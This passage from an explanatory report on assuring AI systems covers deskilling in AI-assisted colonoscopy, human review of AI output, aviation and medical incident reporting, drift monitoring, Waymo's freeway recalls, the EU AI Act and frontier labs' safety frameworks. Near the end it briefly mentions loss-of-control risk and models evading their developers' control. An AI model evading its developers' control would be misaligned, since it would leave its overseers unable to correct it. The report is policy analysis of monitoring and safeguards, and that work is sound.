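The decline may have causes other than lost skill. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use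 of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

A change of habit seems more plausible than a loss of skill. Doctors who expect the software to mark growths may search less actively, and may continue to do so when it is off. The effect on the patient is the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also hardly changed, although there were too few to conclude much from this.

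A newer and better-designed study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it, but after statistical adjustment they did no better or worse once it was taken away than they had before.

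This makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but does not rule one out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also made no clear difference to them while it was on, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. For now, deskilling in medicine is a plausible risk with mixed evidence. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating".

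### When a person and an AI do better together

A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If doctors correct 10 of those errors but overrule the AI in 15 cases where it was right, the number of errors rises to 25.

This seems to be common. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's advice. The earlier trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors using it fits this pattern.

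One of the more promising exceptions is to divide the work between software and a person instead of having the person check everything. In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues simulated this with old German mammograms. The software decided the 63% of cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but together they found more cancers than the radiologists alone (by 2.6 percentage points) and cleared more healthy women (by 1 point). Because nobody checks the cases the software decides, there needs to be strong evidence that it is accurate on them.

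Before lowering the assurance level of the software, a regulator needs to know how much the human contributes. Randomised trials rarely show this, because they seldom include a group in which the AI works alone. MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two without it, and colonoscopy trials show that doctors find more adenomas with software than without, but neither result measures the human's contribution.

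### What aviation adds

Aviation has worked for decades to make people useful as a check. In December 1978, the captain of a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing gear problem. All three people in the cockpit were trained and had the right information, but the other two mentioned the fuel without pressing the captain about it. The engines ran dry, and ten people died.

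Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, training in how to use all the available people, equipment and procedures. It teaches captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to make them. Airlines also assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor the instruments and call out any departure from the plan. Crews regularly practise in a simulator for failures they may face in flight, such as an engine fire.

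Even so, the method has gaps, and someone has to recognise a gap before pilots can train for it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had not trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, let the aircraft stall and did not recover it. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots now train for this situation.

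For AI, EASA wants to extend crew resource management to what it calls "human-AI resource management". EASA expects AI to bring new kinds of human error. Users may follow a wrong recommendation without examining it, for instance, or assume that the system is handling a task that is actually theirs. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for dealing with such errors. The examples below imagine a system that helps a crew choose an airport for an emergency landing:

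| What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimise errors that the design itself invites (HF-26) | Pilots don't have to memorise a runway number on one screen and type it into another |
| Minimise errors in teamwork between person and AI (HF-27) | The display always shows whether the system or the crew is responsible for checking the weather |
| Tolerate users' errors, help users detect them and inform them (HF-28 to HF-30) | If a pilot enters an airport beyond the aircraft's range, the system queries it before acting |
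| Diagnose failures, explain them and propose a solution (HF-31 and HF-32) | The system warns that its weather data is out of date and suggests asking a controller |

Under EASA's HF-27, a company that replaces one of two people with an AI system should review its procedures so that cross-checking stays at least as effective as it was with two people. Uber would have struggled to meet this standard when it removed the second person from its cars. EASA also wants alerts to follow existing cockpit conventions, such as keeping red for warnings, and voice systems not to interrupt pilots who are busy with something else unless the message is more urgent.

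The objectives on failure are limited because a system can report only the failures it detects, and a model that confidently misreads an image does not detect its error. EASA also developed most of its new human-factors objectives for Level 2, where the system can act. For Level 1 systems, which only assist, EASA relies mainly on existing cockpit rules and on explanations of the output. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment received only advice, and it misled most of them. Explanations may not fix this, since a persuasive one can raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

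### What a useful reviewer needs

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's article that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a reviewer needs three other things besides the final say.

Human intervention depends first on time. Even an attentive driver in Uber's car would have had only a few seconds to react. Workload also matters. If a doctor gets 60 alerts in a shift and needs five minutes to check each one properly, checking them all takes five hours, so most alerts will get only a glance.

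Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor who doubts an AI's sepsis score can examine the patient, but someone who sees only the AI's summary of a medical record can't tell what the summary left out. Where possible, reviewers should record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which keeps their judgment somewhat independent and makes disagreements visible.

People with formal authority to overrule an AI must also be able to use it in practice. Allan Tucker, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that doctors might agree with an AI because they fear having to defend overruling it. A hospital can reduce that pressure by treating reasoned disagreement as normal, even when the AI turns out to have been right.

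Finally, reviewers need practice working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They argue that losing some skills is harmless if doctors put the effort they save into something more useful and the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI fails.

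### Does human review justify a lower assurance level?

Meeting all four conditions makes good review possible, but testers still have to plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch, as they do with an automatic monitor. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 30 planted errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in ten. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and shows the screener immediately afterwards that they were tests. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail on purpose because operators would stop trusting it, but planted errors need not have that effect if staff know that some errors are tests and learn immediately which ones.

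Human review can justify a lower assurance level, but only as far as the measured catch rate supports. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the risk halves, which is far less than the hundredfold difference between neighbouring severity ratings in aviation. Reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors to reduce risk that much, and developers should not assume that rate without evidence, as Boeing in effect did when it relied on pilots to respond to MCAS malfunctions. Where harm follows within seconds, developers should normally provide an automatic fallback and assume that the person will catch no errors.

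By this standard, the low rating of Collins's altitude tool is reasonable, because the crew has time, its own instruments and full authority. The case for the sepsis score's rating is weaker. Doctors can examine the patient and disagree with the score, but the FDA asks the maker to show only that users can interpret it correctly. A doctor can understand what "low risk" means and still send home a patient whose score is wrong. Before accepting the doctor's judgement as a safeguard, the FDA could ask for a test that shows doctors a mix of right and wrong scores and measures how many of the wrongly scored patients they would still have treated in time.

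## Incident reports, drift and updates after release

Tests, monitors and human reviewers all miss some dangerous errors, and the rarest may not appear until thousands of people use a system every day. Somebody then has to notice the error, warn everyone else who runs the same system, and correct it without introducing a new fault, which aviation has practiced for decades.

### How aviation learns from failures

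In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots thought a controller's clearance allowed them to descend. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the accident, but United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, spreads such warnings across the industry. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards. In return, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they send the report within ten days and the FAA has not found that they broke another rule in the previous five years. This protection does not cover violations that involve a crime, an accident or a lack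 of competence. The FAA can still record that they broke a rule.

Pilots find it easier to be frank with NASA because it does not regulate them. Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. It received 106,087 reports in 2023. Since 1976 it has sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order fixes, but after it sent an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X.

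The reports show what can go wrong but not how often. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based only on the number of reports. The yearly total rose by 62% between 2020 and 2023, but flying was also recovering from the pandemic.

For more serious events, the law requires a report. In the EU, aviation staff have 72 hours to report certain occurrences to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. US airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and some serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign legal blame. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions, but it can only make recommendations. The FAA can make a fix compulsory by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, and an owner who does not comply is not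 allowed to fly the aircraft.

Even this system can be too slow. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that only gave pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it, even assuming that 99 of every 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

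### Reports and recalls of medical devices

American device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

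MAUDE works best for failures that somebody can see, such as a pump that stops. If stroke software fails to flag a scan, the radiologist reads it later, in its normal turn, and the software's part in the delay may go unnoticed. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 MAUDE reports about devices with AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might concern the AI, but 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

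Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, for about 950 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may be very safe, or their errors may go unreported, and MAUDE cannot show which. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 266 reports and found that only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to have harmed someone as the rest. The FDA says its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices is not meant to give recommendations on these reports, so manufacturers still have to decide for themselves when a wrong prediction counts as a malfunction.

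A *recall* of medical software often means updating the product rather than returning it. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that more testing before release would have found some of the faults. A low recall rate does not prove that devices are safe, because it can also result from companies not looking for errors.

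### How to notice drift

Incident reports are especially bad at revealing drift. If a cancer detection tool used to miss one cancer in ten and now misses two in ten, each miss looks much like the misses doctors already expected. To notice the change, the hospital has to choose a measure, record its normal value and decide how large a change should trigger an investigation.

Suppose the hospital reviews the tool's results after every 100 confirmed cancers. At the original sensitivity of 90%, it expects about 10 misses per review, and it investigates if there are 16 or more. This rule will cause a false alarm in about 4% of reviews if sensitivity is still 90%, and will trigger an investigation in about 87% of reviews if sensitivity has fallen to 80%.

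If the hospital reads 1,000 scans a month and one in 100 shows a cancer, it will take ten months to accumulate 100 cancer cases. In that time, the worse tool misses about ten more cancers than the original would have. Detecting a fall to 85% with the same reliability would take roughly 350 cases, or nearly three years.

Ten such hospitals could collect 100 cancers in a month by pooling their results. But they would then hold 12 reviews a year, with about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool's performance never changed. Pooling can also hide a local problem. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 80% at one of the ten hospitals, combined sensitivity falls only to 89%.

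These calculations assume that the hospital learns the correct diagnosis, or *ground truth*, for every patient. In practice, it may not find out about a missed cancer until the patient returns with symptoms, which is why the MASAI researchers waited two years. If the patient goes to another hospital, the first one may never find out.

Hospitals can get a faster warning by counting how many patients the tool flags, because they don't have to wait for diagnoses. If a tool that normally flags about 50 of every 1,000 scans flags only 25, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. During the first wave of COVID-19 in spring 2020, the share of patients with an alert from Epic's sepsis model more than doubled at 24 American hospitals, from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts. However, a change in the number of alerts does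 not show whether the patients or the model's accuracy has changed, and a model can start flagging the wrong people while the total stays the same.

### What nobody has solved about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, collects the problems that practitioners face with this kind of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It focuses mainly on generative AI, for which even choosing what to measure is difficult because a chatbot's answer can be wrong in many ways.

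Practitioners said that ground truth is often missing and that there are no agreed standards for what to measure or how to respond when something looks abnormal. Some said the uncertainty of monitoring results is largely ignored. For example, a hospital might report "88% this month" without saying that the figure is based on 25 cancers. User feedback doesn't make up for these problems, since people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

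Monitoring is also hard because developers often don't know how customers use a model, and customers cannot inspect the model or its training data. Sharing logs would help, but they may contain private information that companies cannot legally share. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep incidents to themselves, and monitoring costs money. Rao and colleagues mostly report experts' opinions, so their work shows what practitioners find hard but not how often monitoring fails.

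EASA makes the operator's task more definite through what it calls *continuous safety assessment*. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data the system must record in service. They then set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, watch for trends that could erode the safety margin, and resolve any problems they find. EASA provides no numbers, but planning the records before approval avoids the common situation in which a company discovers after an incident that it never saved the relevant data. (This slow monitoring of trends complements the runtime monitors that act within seconds, and does not replace them.)

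### Changing a model without starting again

A developer who discovers drift will often want to retrain the model, but the old test results do not apply to the retrained model. In the United States, the maker of a 510(k) device normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new clearance, manufacturers might leave an outdated model in use to avoid the paperwork.

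The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which Congress authorised in 2022. The agency completed its guidance on PCCPs for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan has three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | Example for a sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short, specific list of planned changes | Retrain on records from new hospitals, with the same inputs and purpose |
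| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Release only if sensitivity is at least 85% on unused data and no patient group does worse than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Fewer missed cases at new hospitals, but possibly more false alarms at old ones |

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a new version without another submission only if that version passes. A change outside the plan, such as using the sepsis tool on children when the FDA authorised it only for adults, needs the usual review.

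This is a good compromise because the FDA judges the test before anyone knows the result. But the plan's reliability depends on its tests. If a test lets a bad version through 5% of the time, a company that tries 20 bad versions can expect one to pass. Reusing the same test data makes this more likely. Small losses in performance could also accumulate if the company compared each version only with the one before it. US law limits a related problem between products by requiring a competitor who uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with later versions released under the plan.

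EASA is stricter in one respect, because it does not allow a model to keep learning while it operates. If models adjusted their weights in flight, two aircraft of the same type could end up with different versions, neither of which the developer had tested. The FDA's guidance mainly concerns updates that a manufacturer tests and releases, but it also allows for automatic updates and for versions adapted to a single hospital.

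Even a well-tested update is safer if the developer releases it gradually. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Releasing it to 1% of those computers first would have revealed the fault with a small fraction of the damage.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

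Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to know whether an update has worked. On 11 and 19 April, six of its driverless cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

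Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software so that cars would recognise construction zones better and slow down if they might be in one. It also improved how it tracked planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the gradual return to late July.

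The fix did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into lanes closed by cones on 9 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

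On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited the construction zones and an incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane events, but the department acted on the severity of the possible harm. It called freeway operation an "imminent hazard" because construction workers were present and the same error kept happening.

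Both the regulator and the company limited the system's operational design domain and left the rest of the service running. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

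This response is proportionate because Waymo's low crash rate comes from ordinary streets, so it supports keeping the cars there but doesn't support returning them to freeways. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so miles driven on older versions may be weak evidence of how safe the current one is.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy, so the pause serves as a temporary one. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second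 problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo fix failed. In September 2025 Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after the update.

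A few weeks without an incident after an update prove little. Suppose cars enter closed lanes about once every two weeks. By the rule of three, a company would need six weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that an update had reduced the rate at all, and more than a year to show a tenfold reduction. Waymo could gather evidence faster by having its cars drive past many real closures with a person at the wheel, which is roughly what it is doing now. Fleet incidents also need quick action because every car runs the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake, as seven did on one day.

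California also lets local emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars enter may have its permit restricted or suspended. The same rules require companies to report more data, which is useful because crash reports alone would have included none of the closed-lane events.

### Reporting duties outside these sectors

Until recently, the developer of an AI product outside a regulated sector had no legal duty to report an incident. A few laws now create one:

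| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrections | Without undue delay |
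| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 72 hours to report safety incidents and was due to take effect in January 2027.

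These duties leave a large gap between them. If a symptom app built on a general-purpose model is not legally a medical device and its advice seriously injures an American user, its maker usually has no duty to tell a federal regulator. California's law would rarely apply either, because it was written for the model's developer and for much larger disasters. Public databases of AI incidents collect some of these cases, but a participant in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Each database also uses its own criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

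Copying ASRS for AI would also be difficult. The FAA can reward pilots for reporting their mistakes by waiving licence suspensions it could otherwise impose. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear being fired or sued. A confidential system for AI would therefore have to protect them from dismissal and limit how courts could use their reports. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it has no comparable protection for those who report ordinary mistakes.

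### Who should investigate

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures of algorithms. The main argument for an independent board is that companies now mostly investigate themselves, and a regulator that approved a product may be reluctant to find fault with its own decision. The board could also notice when the same problem occurs in different sectors, such as one model misleading both doctors and mechanics.

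One objection to a general AI board is that sector investigators already understand the settings where failures happen. The road safety agency and the NTSB are both examining a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and a general board would know less about roads than either. There is a stronger case for a board that handles failures no existing body covers and lends AI specialists to the bodies that already investigate the rest.

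Such a board would need the power to demand evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to study major computer security failures, could not compel companies to cooperate, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Airliners carry flight recorders that preserve evidence for investigators, but an AI company may have replaced the model by the time investigators arrive. As Rao and colleagues note, an AI agent can respond differently to the same request each time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure even with the original model. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its inputs and outputs, and a record of every action it took, so companies would have to start saving these before anything went wrong.

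## Severity tiers for general-purpose AI

A man of 58 tells a chatbot that his chest feels tight and asks whether it could be indigestion. Advice to call an ambulance may save his life, but if he is having a heart attack and the chatbot suggests an antacid, he may die at home. An aircraft maker would have to list a potentially fatal failure and rate its severity early in the design. But if the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has declared no medical purpose, no operational design domain (ODD) defines which patients and symptoms the chatbot can handle, and no assurance level sets how much checking it needs.

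Questions like his are common. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, which it said was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it on 60 written cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of its answers to emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. The test included deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figure doesn't show how often real users get bad advice today.

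Testing the model alone would not be enough either. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios, and gave most of them a chatbot to consult. By themselves, the 2024 models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Chatbot users often left out important details or did not pick out the right suggestion.

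Suppose people ask a chatbot about chest pain 10 million times a year, and 2% of them (200,000) are having a heart attack. If it wrongly reassures 1% of those 200,000 and one in ten of the people it reassures dies as a result, it causes 200 deaths. It might also persuade 10,000 people having heart attacks to get help when they would have stayed at home, which would save 1,000 lives if one in ten of them would otherwise have died. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. A company selling a device for this purpose would have to estimate them. But US law defines a device by its intended use, so a chatbot with no declared medical purpose can stay outside the FDA's device classes.

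### How the EU AI Act grades risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also grades most systems by their intended use. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires some others, including chatbots, to be disclosed as AI. It adds no requirements for most other systems.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. One, which the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The other is a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, running power grids and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Software sold to a hospital for sorting emergency patients is therefore high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot only has to tell users that it is a machine, even when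 its answer in effect decides whether a man with chest pain goes to hospital.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, redefined a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that shortens the wait for a lift does not qualify unless a malfunction could hurt somebody. The failure test is useful because a company cannot avoid it by describing its product differently. But it applies only to components of products or AI systems, and a chatbot on a phone is usually neither a regulated product nor part of one.

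The Act has no equivalent of aviation's levels A to D within the high-risk category. Software that ranks job applicants and software that guides a surgical robot are both subject to requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Some of these requirements can still demand more effort for one system than for another. Article 14, for example, requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The provider must design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, overrule its output and stop it with a button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state, which is a better requirement than a plain off switch, but Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping and no share of errors that the overseer has to catch. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects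 that the Act's categories are rigid and that providers largely certify themselves.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties, which include documenting their models and informing the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Training computation is easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do and doesn't show how badly a particular answer could hurt someone.

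The legal definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, so a fault that misled millions of patients might count. But most large Western developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice that names only four risks every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider public health, but they are the first to judge whether a health risk is systemic. The European Parliament notes that following the Code does not give developers a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would, and that the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models by October 2026.

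A company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk medical product becomes responsible for it. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give it access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a line in its terms of use might be enough. The exemption makes sense when customers ignore that restriction, but it also rewards a provider for disclaiming a use it knows is common.

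### The timetable, and three kinds of product

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
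| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, on quality management, until October 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the requirements to the availability of standards or other support. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies may have to comply before the remaining standards exist. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus mostly delayed them without fixing them.

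A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason not to update outdated models, which is the problem the FDA's change control plans are meant to avoid.

The Act treats aviation and medicine, the two fields NIST recommends as models, differently. Its first annex lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B only through the sector's own rules.

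| Product | Section | How the high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | B | The Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules |
| Machinery | B, moved from A in 2026 | The Commission must add requirements that reflect them to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | A | They apply directly, alongside the device regulations |

Aviation therefore keeps its own regulator and approval process. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls the aviation amendment a technical correction that extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. An aircraft developer will mostly meet the Act's requirements through EASA's rules, such as those it proposed in November 2025.

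Medical devices may soon follow aircraft into Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Lawmakers left devices in Section A when they passed the Omnibus. But the wider revision of the device rules was still pending in late November 2026, with a European Parliament vote planned for December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

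When members of Parliament considered the same move for the Omnibus, the campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that come with it. Team-NB, an association of the notified bodies that assess devices, replies that developers would still have had to meet the same requirements through the device rules. Who is right depends on what the Commission would have to write into those rules. Requiring it to reflect the requirements by a fixed date, as for machinery, would protect patients much better than requiring it to take them into account.

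A second change, the Commission's softer classification rules, could matter as much. Under the Act, AI in a device is high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment. If the softer rules put more software in the self-certified Class I, that software would also leave the high-risk category.

### Capability thresholds

The largest AI developers grade their most powerful models by what the models can do, whatever their intended use. They publish their safety plans in *frontier safety frameworks*, which they revise often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully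 help someone with basic training create a known threat. The "Critical" threshold covers more dangerous abilities, such as helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

Google DeepMind sets similar "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release. Anthropic went further in May 2025, applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons. The safeguards included filters on the model's inputs and outputs and better protection against theft. Anthropic put the severity of possible harm first, as NIST advises, because it could not yet measure the risk.

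The companies can also relax these commitments. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short, and committed to publishing regular risk reports instead. It argued that one company pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but aviation regulators do not let one manufacturer skip a test because another has skipped it. Competition is therefore a better argument for a common rule for all developers than for weaker promises.

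California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the law, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

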